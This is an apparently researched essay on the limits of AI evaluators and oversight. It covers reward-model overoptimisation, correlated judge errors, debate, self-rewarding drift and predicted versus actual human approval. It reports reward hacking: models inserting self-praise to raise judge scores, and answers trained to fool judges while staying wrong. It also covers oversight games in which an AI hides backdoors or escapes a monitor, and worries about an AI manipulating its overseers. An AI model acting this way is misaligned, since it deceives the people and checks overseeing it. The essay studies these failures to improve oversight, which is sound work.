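The formula comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. It describes the mildest form of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. If every object had the same error variance, expected quality would always rise with the score, though by less than the score suggests. But true quality eventually fell in their experiments, so this kind of random error could not fully explain the results. Gao et al. mainly suspect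 that optimisation produces objects unlike any in the evaluator's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the evaluator may keep giving higher scores to longer answers long after the extra length stops helping.

### Why low average error is not enough

A reward model's training error is an average over its training data, but a model trained on its scores soon produces answers that differ from that data. Developers usually measure how far the model has moved from its starting point with the KL divergence, which is 0 if the model still gives every answer with its original probability. If the model now gives only answers that used to make up a share s of its output, in the same proportions as before, the divergence is log(1/s).

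If the evaluator overrates one answer in 1,000, a model that has learned to give only those answers has a divergence of log(1,000), or 6.9, from the original model. Gao and colleagues reached a divergence of about 10 in one of their experiments. The same evaluator could therefore be right about 99.9% of the model's answers before training and wrong about all of them afterwards.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao proved a related result in 2023, which Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) describe in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. For a simple class of reward models, the usual way of fitting to human choices converges on the right scores as data accumulate. A system trained on those scores can still fail, but one trained on deliberately cautious scores succeeds if the comparisons cover the right kinds of answers. That condition is hard to meet for unreadable states, because people can't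 compare them and the labels have to come from label transfer.

### How quality rises and then falls

Measuring the decline with people would have taken a huge number of human labels, so Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels. They then optimised GPT-3 models against the smaller reward models and used the gold model to check whether the answers had improved.

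They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers and the program keeps the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, the model itself changes to produce higher-scoring answers. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed these curves:

best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

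The constants α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. Roughly, α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how soon it starts to fall. For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. With invented values of 1 for α and 0.2 for β, the gold score is 0.90 with 10 samples, 1.25 with 1,000 and 1.16 with 60,000. Going from 1,000 to 60,000 samples makes the chosen answer slightly worse, although the reward model scores it higher.

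Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n curve to experiments with up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more labels both delayed the decline in quality, but fewer than about 2,000 comparisons helped very little. Enlarging the model being optimised from 1.2 to 6 billion parameters made little difference to where quality peaked.

These results come from an earlier generation of models, and a larger "gold" reward model stood in for human judgment. The curves therefore show how far a small learned evaluator departs from the gold model, and leave out anything the gold model got wrong about people. Gao and colleagues also warn that their models were too weak to manipulate an evaluator deliberately. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same reinforcement learning curve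 fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. That paper used GPT-4's verdicts in place of true quality, so it has the same limitation.

Aouad and colleagues asked how much optimisation a given number of comparisons can support. In their model, the quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If M is the number of comparisons, K is the divergence allowed, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a prompt, then

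gain in true quality ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

The gain stops growing when it reaches the limit set by the allowed divergence or the limit set by the amount of data, whichever is lower. Extra data raises the second limit very slowly. With σ and p both at 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it from 3.8 to 5.2, an increase of 37% for 500 times the data. If developers allow much more divergence than log(pM), they get no further benefit and risk overoptimisation.

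The researchers used a reward model with 70 billion parameters to label the comparisons, then trained evaluators with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on them. For each of 128 new prompts, they picked the highest-scoring of up to 8,192 answers. The best achievable quality closely followed the predicted √(log M) curve, though a plain logarithm fitted about equally well for the smallest evaluator. They have not yet tested the law with human choices.

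In their proof, an answer that never appeared in any comparison has average expected quality, whatever its score. This result depends on assuming that answers are independent, whereas real evaluators generalise from similar examples. But the assumption may be close to correct for an unreadable state that resembles nothing people have compared.

Errors can also grow without any obvious collapse. In *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal*, a 2026 paper that uses a judge's estimate of indistinguishability as a reward, models trained repeatedly on the same database-query problems. The judge's average score for wrong answers rose from between 0.36 and 0.40 to between 0.47 and 0.49, while its score for right answers stayed near 0.95. In a separate run with a judge of answer quality, the model drifted into a format that the benchmark rejects, and its final benchmark score was 0.0%. The reward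 had not risen during the drift, but the judge did not penalise the new format, so training did not correct it.

### What helps, and how much

The most common remedy is a KL divergence penalty, which keeps the model close to its starting point. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked like stopping training early, because the gold score at any given divergence was the same with or without it, though they thought this might depend on their settings. A penalty can therefore keep a model from going past the gold score's peak, but developers have to know where the peak is. They can ask people when the answers are readable, but for states people can't read they would have to judge by the eventual results, if there are any.

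Another remedy is an ensemble, which averages several evaluators so that their separate mistakes partly cancel. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, use a standard formula for how many independent judges an ensemble is worth. For J judges with equal error variances and an average correlation of ρ between their errors,

effective number of judges = J / (1 + (J − 1) × ρ)

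In one of their tests, four judges gave about as much information as 1.5 independent ones, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56. In the earlier example, four independent judges would cut the error variance on unreadable objects from 4 to 1, and an average score of 4 would imply a quality of 2. With the equivalent of 1.5 independent judges, the variance falls only to 2.7, and the same score implies a quality of 1.1.

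Combining judges brought only a small practical gain. Afrin and Shihab had a weak model write 32 answers to each of 120 school maths problems, then used the judges to choose one answer per problem. Averaging five judges' scores led to a correct choice 2.8 percentage points more often than using a typical single judge. The choice was still correct for only 10% of the problems, although about 37% had at least one correct answer among the 32. More elaborate ways of combining the scores did not reliably beat a plain average. The ensemble did reduce how much the chosen answers' scores overstated their quality.

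Afrin and Shihab prove that developers can't detect an error that all the judges share by checking whether the judges disagree. If three judges each give an answer 8 points, the answer may deserve 8, or it may deserve 5 and all three have overrated it by 3. The scores are the same either way, so developers need evidence that doesn't come from the judges, such as an answer key.

Developers can also subtract a penalty for uncertainty from each score. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) proposes that reward models output a probability distribution over scores, which would give the penalty a principled basis. Whether the penalty corrects the ranking depends on its size. In the earlier example, the errors have standard deviations of 0.5 for the readable object and 2 for the unreadable one. Subtracting one standard deviation leaves scores of 1.5 and 2, so the wrong object still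 scores higher. Subtracting two leaves 1 and 0, so the right object scores higher. However, developers have to estimate those standard deviations. According to *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026), methods of this kind have strong guarantees but are rarely applicable, because the usual way to calculate the uncertainty gives little guidance for modern language models.

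Fresh labels address the problem more directly. Developers stop partway, collect human judgments of the model's new answers, retrain the reward model and continue. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their reinforcement learning curve. Splitting the same total distance d into k rounds adds

β × d × log k

to the gold score. With invented values of 0.3 for α and 0.1 for β, quality peaks at 0.74 when d is 7.4 and has slipped to 0.70 when d is 10. Four rounds would raise the 0.70 to about 2.1, and each further fourfold increase in rounds would add the same amount again. This is a calculation, not an experiment, and it assumes that α and β stay the same in every round. It also does nothing about the ordinary random error in the first example.

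A reward is harder to exploit when part of it comes from a fixed rule. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which presents a model that predicts how software environments respond to an agent's actions, found that models could get higher scores from an AI judge by inserting self-praise into their predictions. The paper therefore used a program to check the parts of each prediction that have a single right answer, where praise doesn't raise the score. This works only where a rule can determine the right answer, and for latent vectors a rule can usually check only the final answer.

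### Errors that pass from level to level

Many oversight designs have one evaluator depend on another. In Christiano's ladder of codes, for instance, an amplified human judges each level with help from the level below. Suppose a yes-or-no verdict passes through five levels, and each one flips it 5% of the time, independently of the others. The final verdict is right if the number of flips is even, so

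chance of a correct verdict = (1 + (1 − 2 × 0.05)⁵) / 2

This comes to 79.5%. With ten levels it would be 67%, and with twenty 56%, barely better than a coin toss.

Checking at each level can prevent most of this. If three independent judges are each right 90% of the time, their majority vote is right 97.2% of the time: all three are right in 72.9% of cases, and exactly two are right in 24.3%. In the five-level chain, using three independent judges at every level, each right 95% of the time, raises the final accuracy from 79.5% to 96.5%.

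If the three judges always make the same mistakes, voting leaves the accuracy at 90%. Partial overlap also greatly reduces the benefit of voting. Suppose all three judges get the same 5% of cases wrong, and their remaining errors are independent. Each is still right 90% of the time, but the majority is right only 94.2% of the time, and adding more judges of the same kind cannot raise that above 95%.

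### Do AI judges make the same mistakes?

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured the overlap. Two very accurate models will agree often simply because both are usually right, so the measure subtracts the agreement that their accuracy would produce by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

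It also takes account of the probability each model gives to every option, and two different wrong answers count as disagreement.

Researchers had nine models judge the answers of 39 others to 8,707 hard exam questions, without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this is legitimate, because good models deserve higher scores and tend to resemble good judges. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B rated its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as 71% correct and Llama 3.1 70B as 67% correct. On a multiple-choice version graded with an answer key, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% and Llama 3.1 70B scored 51%. Using a different model as the judge is therefore not enough to avoid favouritism.

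Similarity also limits what a strong model can learn from a weak one. Goel and colleagues repeated Burns and colleagues' weak-to-strong experiment, using 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. The strong models improved more when their mistakes differed from the weak models' mistakes. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy.

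Goel and colleagues found that, across 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. If that continues, ensembles will become less useful just as people come to rely on them more. However, the models date from 2024 or earlier, and the similarity measure covers only multiple-choice questions. The study also could not show that similarity itself causes evaluators to favour models similar to themselves.

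### Weaker models overseeing stronger ones

A chain of evaluators can also extend upwards in ability. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of a stronger one still. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate how often this would work. They had language models play four games in which one side tries to defeat oversight:

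- In Mafia, villagers try to identify a hidden killer among them.
- In Debate, a judge decides which of two debaters is right.
- In Backdoor Code, one model hides a malicious function in a program and another looks for it.
- In Wargames, an AI system tries to escape from a fictional company while a monitor tries to stop it.

They gave every model an Elo rating for each role, as in chess:

chance that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating) / 400))

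They then fitted lines showing how these ratings rise with a model's general ability and calculated the chance that every step in a chain would succeed.

Adding steps makes each step easier but creates more chances to fail. Suppose the final system is 500 points above the first overseer in general ability, each point of ability adds one point to a rating in the game, and an overseer has a 200-point advantage over an opponent of equal ability. A single step succeeds 15.1% of the time. With two steps, each succeeds 42.9% of the time, and both succeed 18.4% of the time. The chance that every step succeeds falls to 16.4% with three steps and 13.5% with four, so two steps are best in this example.

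With the fitted lines and the best number of steps, a gap of 400 points in general ability gave these results:

| Game | Chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

Debate's 51.7% is much higher than the other three figures but almost no better than guessing, because a judge who picks a side at random wins 50% of the time. All four figures fall further as the gap widens.

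The absolute numbers shouldn't carry much weight because the games are simple, the models deceived only because a prompt told them to, and the researchers tested single steps and calculated the rest. The calculation also treats the steps as independent, but a model that escaped oversight at one step would be the overseer at the next, which would probably make later failures more likely. Still, the results don't support the idea that a chain of small steps is safe just because each step is small.

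### Debate as a source of labels

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, May 2026) tests whether debate helps a weak judge label a stronger model's answers. One copy of the strong model, the proposer, answers a problem, and another copy, the critic, decides whether it agrees. Each then argues for its own position, rather than an assigned one, over two rounds, and the weaker judge labels the answer correct or incorrect. The researchers compared this with consultancy, in which only the proposer argues.

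They used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, all with answers that a program could check. The second column below shows debate's advantage over consultancy in macro-F1, which averages performance on correct and incorrect answers so that a judge can't score well by approving everything. The last two columns show the share of a sample of the judge's correct verdicts in which it had checked the answer itself.

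| Strong model and judge | Gain from debate | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B (code) | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash (logic) | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 (logic) | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B (code) | +1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B (code) | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

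The last two gains are too small to distinguish from zero. The first depends partly on the wording of the judge's prompt, since it fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt.

In the three pairs where debate helped, the share of wrong answers that the judge approved fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points. These errors matter because a model trained on the labels is rewarded for every wrong answer the judge approves. The critic often gave the judge something definite to check, such as an input that would make the program fail.

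Debate failed in pairs where the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In those pairs, the judge also tended to summarise the critic's objection instead of testing it. In all five pairs, the critic was better at checking answers than at producing them, so that advantage alone was not enough to make debate work.

Later rounds of argument made almost no difference, so a single critique gave essentially the same benefit with less computation. On the programming problems, adding a second proposer instead of a critic did not help, so the gain from the critic there didn't come simply from using more computation.

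These conditions are only a reasonable hypothesis, because they rest on five pairs. Elasky and colleagues also tested only the labels. Nobody trained a model on them, so we don't know whether the advantage would last once a proposer had learned to persuade the judge. Unreadable states add another difficulty, since a judge can run a program on the critic's input but may have no such test for a claim about a latent vector.

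### Evaluators that learn from their own verdicts

Developers can remove people from the process by letting a model reward its own answers. In *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), the reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability that the model already assigns to it. Training on this reward makes likely answers more likely. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 40%, and each round of training squares the odds between them. The wrong answer's share rises to 69% after one round, 84% after two and 96% after three. If the right answer had started at 60%, its share would have risen in the same way.

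Several groups have reported this kind of drift. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) lists studies in which models trained on their own consensus moved towards whichever answer they favoured at the start, or settled on trivial answers that always agreed. The learning signal can also disappear. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) found that a model's preferred and rejected answers grew more alike during training, until the model learned almost nothing from comparing them.

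The most detailed evidence comes from *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026). A 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 answered school maths problems, judged its own answers without an answer key, and was then trained to prefer the answers it had accepted. Zhou kept its accuracy low by making it answer without reasoning first. After training, the model accepted 94% of its answers, up from 72%, but its accuracy was still about 20%.

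The judge had not simply become more lenient. In a smaller sample, Zhou gave the wrong answers to the original, unchanged judge, and the share it accepted still rose from 65% to 89%. The answers had become more convincing. They also fooled models that had played no part in the training:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before the training | After the training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% |
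| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3 14B | 57% | 77% |
| Qwen3 4B, Llama and Gemma, all three accepting | 44% | 55% |

Training against the three-model ensemble raised the share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted from 41% to 73%. A larger judge that was not used in training accepted 85%, up from 56%. This is the shared-error problem again, but here training selected for the errors the judges had in common.

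The gap between the acceptance rate and the true accuracy was much smaller when the model was already good. It can't exceed the share of answers that are wrong. When Zhou let the model reason first, its accuracy was 84% and the gap was only 9 points. With Gemma as the model in training, drift appeared in three runs out of five, so it is common in these conditions but not inevitable.

Requiring the judge to write down its own answer before using the one it was given cut the share of wrong answers it accepted to 1.2%. Only telling it to recompute the answer left that share at 72%. In a stricter version, the judge solved the problem without seeing the given answer and accepted only a match. When this version provided the training reward, it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three runs. But the judge has to be able to solve the problems, and this one solved 93% of them. In a similar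 test on programming, making a weaker judge commit to its own solution first made its verdicts worse. The method also needs a definite answer to compare, so it offers little help in judging whether a vector represents a dangerous plan.

In these experiments, a model changed its answers to suit a judge. Retraining an evaluator only on its own labels is a slightly different case, and none of the experiments varied the amount of fresh human data, so they don't show how much would prevent drift. A simple calculation gives an idea of what matters. Suppose each round of self-labelling adds 2 percentage points of error, and a share f of the labels in each round comes from people who make no mistakes. If the retrained evaluator's error rate matches that of its labels, the error levels off at

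2 × (1 − f) / f percentage points

The evaluator's error settles at 18 points with 10% human labels and at 2 points with 50%, but keeps growing with none. The human labels must also cover the same kinds of objects as the machine labels. If people label only readable objects, the evaluator may stay accurate on those, but f, the share of human labels, remains zero for the unreadable ones. Developers can avoid this if they can follow each unreadable state to a result that people can judge.

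## Does predicted approval still count as human approval?

Even if an evaluator always predicted the verdict that people would have given, no person would have actually given it. Whether that matters depends on why developers wanted human approval. A perfect prediction is just as useful if they wanted approval only as evidence of which pictures or plans are good, but it may not be if they also wanted people to keep control over decisions that affect them.

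### Actual, predicted and idealised approval

Discussions of oversight use "approval" for at least three things. The code reviewer who misses timing bugs shows how they differ:

- **Actual approval:** she reads a program and passes it.
- **Predicted approval:** a model estimates that she would pass a program she hasn't read.
- **Idealised approval:** the verdict she would give if she knew and understood more. If the program has a timing bug, she would reject it.

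A model could predict her actual verdicts perfectly and still get her idealised verdict wrong for every program with a timing bug. Developers can test the prediction by showing her the program, and a claim about her idealised verdict by teaching her about timing bugs and asking again.

The second test doesn't work for a vector that nobody could ever understand. No amount of teaching would give her the knowledge that the claim assumes, so nothing she said could confirm or refute it. Training a model on the verdicts of increasingly well-informed people wouldn't settle the matter either, because the model would still have to extrapolate to the verdict of someone who fully understood the vector.

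There may be no single idealised verdict to predict. A person may reach different conclusions depending on the order in which they hear the arguments, or on whether they think about them for a day or a month.

### Agents that act on predicted approval

Christiano based a design on predicted approval in his 2014 essay *Approval directed agents*. An AI agent called Arthur estimates how highly his human overseer, Hugh, would rate each possible action if Hugh considered it at length. Arthur then takes the action with the highest expected rating, and Hugh rarely rates anything himself.

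If Arthur had a system that could answer questions in plain English, he would ask it how Hugh would rate an action from 0 to 1 if Hugh understood the situation and had a few hours to decide. This goes beyond predicting the real Hugh, because it assumes he understands the situation. The assumption is small for a chess position but very large for a state he cannot inspect.

Arthur only acts when an action looks good to both of them, so his decisions are limited by the weaker of the two. Christiano gives several reasons why Hugh might still want such an agent:

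- Hugh can oversee many agents at once, since the ratings take none of his time.
- The imagined Hugh can think about each decision for longer than would ever be practical.
- He can also rate much smaller decisions, such as each step in a chess program's search. With careful thought behind billions of small choices, the whole system could be much smarter than Hugh.
- He can have powerful computers, many assistants and the benefit of hindsight.
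- Arthur can help the real Hugh become a better overseer, or oversee a more capable successor himself.

Most of these benefits come from an improved Hugh who doesn't exist, so developers can't check his ratings by asking the real one.

Christiano also expected the design to fail gracefully. If Hugh rated actions carelessly, Arthur would do mediocre work, and Hugh would probably notice. A system with the wrong goal might instead try to hide the problem from him.

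Arthur may still take bad risks if Hugh's ratings don't reflect how bad each outcome is. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur drives. Suppose Hugh instead gives 1 to a safe crossing, 0.999 to a detour and 0 to driving onto a bridge that collapses. Driving still has an expected rating of 0.99, but the detour is now rated higher, so Arthur takes it. Christiano would also have Hugh rate crossing highly only if Arthur knew the bridge was safe.

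Even in this design, prediction only partly replaces the person. Christiano wanted Hugh to make Arthur sometimes consult Hugh on important decisions, even when Arthur already knew the answer. Arthur would then also ask when he wrongly believed he knew it. This is a good reason to keep asking people even if predictions are usually right.

Christiano worried that if Hugh were imagined thinking for a very long time, his priorities might change. He might come to care less about the real world, or decide that he was living in a simulation. "A few hours" at a desk seemed much safer to Christiano. The shorter period keeps the prediction close to something people could check, but it gives up much of the extra ability that made the imagined Hugh attractive.

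### Objections, and a sceptic's second look

One commenter on the essay imagined an exact simulation of Hugh rating every action Arthur could take. A search over those actions would find one whose description brainwashed the simulated Hugh into approving it. A respondent answered that this danger is greater if Hugh rates long sequences of actions instead of single ones, and that Hugh should be smarter than whatever process proposes the actions, which amplification is supposed to ensure. But the respondent conceded that a long enough search will still find actions that Hugh misjudges, which is the familiar problem of overoptimisation.

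Another commenter worried that if Hugh could approve a change of overseer, a manipulator would have to persuade him only once, instead of deceiving him about every decision.

In 2026, a researcher who had always doubted that amplification would work tried to keep the idea of approval-directed agents without it. He started with a simpler problem, in which an agent that maximises the output of a scoring function may rewrite the function to give higher scores. If the agent judges plans with its current function, though, rewriting it usually scores badly. Similarly, an agent that wants a person's future approval may manipulate them to get it, but manipulation should score badly if the agent judges plans by what the person would approve of now.

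He saw two difficulties. A person couldn't inspect billions of plans written in an AI system's internal terms, so the system would need a learned substitute, whose judgments might come to differ from the person's. The substitute would also be limited by what the person knew. If the system were inventing a new technology, an imitation of its overseer couldn't tell whether an unfamiliar technical plan was any good.

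He nevertheless found an encouraging parallel in human pride. Someone who takes pride in being honest, partly because a person they admire values honesty, would not usually want to win that person's praise through a trick. Imagining the person's disapproval puts them off, even if the trick would work. This suggests that capable minds can act on imagined approval without trying to manipulate the real person. It doesn't show how to build such a mind, and he wrote that he didn't know whether the idea led to safe AI. A commenter raised what seems to me the main problem, that nothing corrects imagined approval if it drifts away from what is good.

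### Replacing a committee with a prediction of it

Bridgers, Jain and colleagues, who worked on oversight at Google DeepMind, argued that AI systems will still need human input even when they can judge most things better than people can. They reasoned that human values keep changing, and that people are "definitionally" more accurate than an AI system on questions about those values.

A commenter disagreed, arguing that researchers should try to learn a notion of human values that is robust to people's inconsistency, instead of trying to make people more accurate. People give different answers in different contexts, and they sometimes reject their own answers when asked to reflect. He also argued that a committee reviewing an AI system's proposal is a physical system, so a good enough AI system could predict its verdict and use the prediction as feedback. If the prediction was accurate, the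 committee would not need to meet. Holding the meeting might even be worse, because the AI system could manipulate the committee's members.

In their reply, Bridgers and colleagues accepted that "accuracy" was a misleading word. They meant that people are the source of information about human values, even if that information is hard to get. They argued that people would still have to assess whether the system had learned the right notion of values and whether its predictions were accurate. If the system did well, it might need less human input, but people would have to continue some checks because values change and a system may behave differently in use than in testing.

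I think the commenter is right that an accurate prediction contains the same information as the meeting, but people would still need to check that the predictions are accurate. Developers would have to hold a random sample of the meetings and compare the results with the predictions. If they found no disagreements, they could skip most later meetings.

His argument about manipulation is weaker. A search for a proposal that the predicted committee will accept can find a misleading one, just as the search over Hugh's ratings did, and no one would be there to notice.

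States that people can't inspect weaken the case for both predicted and actual approval. If a committee can't understand a proposal, even a perfect prediction of its vote predicts an uninformed one, and holding the real meeting wouldn't help because the members still wouldn't understand what they were voting on.

### Dividing the work between people and AI

Bridgers and colleagues proposed two ways of combining human and AI judgment. In rater assistance, an AI system helps a person by finding evidence or pointing out flaws. In hybridisation, people and AI systems work separately, and each case goes to whichever is likely to judge it better.

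*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested both on 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. Careful human raters had already labelled each sentence as accurate or inaccurate. An AI rater searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times. Its verdict was the most common answer, and its confidence was the share of valid attempts that gave that answer. When confidence was 62% or lower, the sentence went to people recruited online.

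| Who rated the sentences | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone, by majority vote | 80.6% |
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| AI, with people rating the low-confidence cases | 89.3% |
| The same, with the AI's evidence shown to people | 91.3% |

People were less accurate overall but better on the 280 sentences that the AI rater found hard, where they were right 71.3% of the time and it was right 60.5% of the time. The gain from dividing the work is

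gain = share of cases sent to people × (people's accuracy on them − AI's accuracy on them)

Here that is 0.146 × 10.8, or about 1.6 percentage points.

Showing people only search results and quotations improved their accuracy when the AI rater's verdict was right and did no significant harm when it was wrong. When people also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they did worse than unassisted raters on the cases the AI got wrong. Bridgers (2024) had warned against raters giving up their own judgment and defaulting to the assistant in *Scalable Oversight*, a talk the year before.

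After more practice, people's individual accuracy without help rose from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set, and the evidence no longer made a significant difference. Showing people the AI rater's full reasoning, verdicts and confidence now made them less accurate. Dividing the cases still helped, raising accuracy to 90.3%.

This is good evidence for keeping people involved in tasks they can do. But involving them improves accuracy only if they are better than the AI rater on some identifiable set of cases. If people could only guess about a vector, sending them the cases the rater finds hard would lower accuracy whenever the rater did better than chance on those cases. Jain and colleagues could also use correct labels to find the best confidence threshold, but developers have no such labels for states that people can't read.

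People could instead help shape general principles rather than judge individual states. Bridgers and colleagues describe a process in which people deliberate over a series of questions, and an AI system uses their answers to draft principles and show how they would apply in different situations. People then criticise the draft, and the system can point out where their criticisms contradict their earlier answers. People never have to read an internal state, but someone still has to determine whether the principles are applied correctly to states that nobody can read.

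Some of the researchers have since left Google DeepMind to found a nonprofit, Sampura Research, with an initial grant of $11 million. Deccan Chronicle's *Former Google Researchers Are Planning AI-Human Hybrid to Prevent Rogue Models* (2026) presents their plan as a response to companies' use of AI to oversee AI. The group's first aim is to build better judges by combining human and AI abilities.

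### Does hypothetical consent bind anyone?

Philosophers have long argued about whether it matters that someone would have agreed to something. John Rawls defended two principles of justice by arguing that people would choose them if they didn't know their own talents, tastes or ambitions. Ronald Dworkin replied in *The Original Position* (1973) that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all".

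He gives the example of two people who discover in the middle of a poker hand that the deck is a card short. One wants to cancel the hand, but the other is about to win and refuses. Perhaps the second player would have accepted a rule about short decks before the game, but he never did. Saying he would have only draws attention to the real argument, that cancelling is fair and sensible.

In another example, Dworkin would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday, before he learned that it was valuable. That doesn't make it fair for a court to force him to sell it at that price on Wednesday.

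Dworkin allows that hypothetical consent sometimes matters. If a doctor finds a man unconscious and bleeding, and has every reason to think he would accept a transfusion, that helps justify giving him one. The man was already inclined to accept, so he lost nothing by not being asked.

Predicted approval has its strongest claim to count as human approval in cases like the transfusion. If developers correctly predict what people would say now about something they understand, people lose little by not being asked. Idealised approval is more like Rawls's argument, because it relies on the choices of people in a very different position. Dworkin's painting example doesn't carry over directly, since Rawls's people know less than real people and the people in an idealised verdict know more. But the poker example does carry over. If people would approve of a plan once they understood it, their reasons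 for approving are what has to justify the plan. The poker player can hear those reasons and argue with them, whereas people who can't read a state hear only that they would have approved.

Stark (2000), in *Hypothetical Consent and Justification*, argues that Dworkin's objection applies more narrowly than its supporters assume. Most moral rules don't depend on consent. People must not harm others needlessly, for example, whether or not they agreed to that rule. A philosopher can therefore use hypothetical agreement to explain why such a rule is binding without claiming that it replaces actual agreement. By the same argument, developers don't need everyone's consent before training a model not to deceive people. But this argument supports general rules, and it is hard to extend to an evaluator's verdict on a particular state.

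In *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, Enoch defends a larger role for hypothetical consent by separating two concerns about autonomy. Non-alienation is roughly about whether a decision fits a person's own deep commitments, and sovereignty is about whether the person has the final say. Schwan draws a similar distinction between authenticity and sovereignty when writing about patients' capacity to make decisions.

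An accurate evaluator can help with the first concern, since its verdicts may fit people's values very well. But predicting what people would do with the final say doesn't give it to them. I think this is the best answer to the commenter who would cancel the committee meeting. The prediction could replace the information the meeting provides, but the members would lose their power to decide unless they had agreed to the arrangement.

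### Predicting what a patient would choose

A version of this dispute arises in medical practice. Between a quarter and a third of hospitalised adults lack the capacity to decide when key decisions come up, according to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*. Doctors often turn to a relative or another surrogate, who tries to choose what the patient would have chosen. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* points out that this approach combines a factual question, what the patient would have decided, with a moral claim that others should act on the answer. A more accurate predictor helps answer the factual question but doesn't support the moral claim.

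When the best treatment is unclear, surrogates identify the patient's preference only slightly more often than chance, as Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) report in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*. An earlier proposal was to survey many people about hypothetical treatments, then predict a patient's choice from characteristics such as age and gender. Critics objected that respecting a patient requires attending to her own values and reasons, and that what similar people want is the wrong kind of evidence.

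*Autonomy-based criticisms of the patient preference predictor* (Jardas, Wasserman and Wendler, 2022) defended the proposal against objections of this kind. *The Patient preference predictor and the objection from higher-order preferences* (Mainz, 2023) raised another objection, that patients may care about how others make the decision as well as which treatment they receive. For example, someone might want her sister to decide even if an algorithm would predict her wishes more accurately.

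Earp and colleagues proposed a personalised predictor to answer some of these objections. They would train a language model on material such as a patient's own emails, medical records and past choices, ideally with permission given in advance. In their example, a 26-year-old woman is in a persistent vegetative state and left no instructions, and her husband and parents disagree about tube feeding. Her own writing might suggest that she would want it, even if a survey showed that most women like her would refuse.

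Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, objects that such a model adds nothing useful. If the woman once wrote to a friend about tube feeding, her family can read the message. Training a model on the message removes information about when she wrote it, to whom, and whether she was joking. If she wrote nothing relevant, the model must rely on patterns in other people's text, but it may still sound like her. Marchegiani would instead use AI to find the patient's own statements and show them word for word, with their dates and sources.

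There seems to be a middle ground between unhelpful and unnecessary. The evidence might be spread over hundreds of remarks about independence, risk and religion, none of which settles the question alone, and a model might combine them better than a distressed relative could. But Marchegiani is right that the family couldn't tell from the model's answer whether it came from the woman's words or from other people's. Activation oracles raise a similar problem when they give a fluent answer that depends little on the activations.

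Replying to earlier critics in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) accept that nobody can fully confirm predictions of a patient's preferences, because the patient may have left no record of them and may die or recover with different views. They suggest asking healthy people about hypothetical treatments and comparing their answers with the predictions of surrogates and models. A prototype from another group reached up to 70.6% accuracy, similar to or better than typical estimates of surrogates' accuracy. Earp and colleagues want such tools to inform surrogates and doctors, and in most cases not to make the decision alone.

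Even a good prediction can go out of date. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their preferences in unpredictable ways. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 experienced surrogates, 21 of whom supported using patient preference predictors, but a common view was that surrogates should determine how decisions are made.

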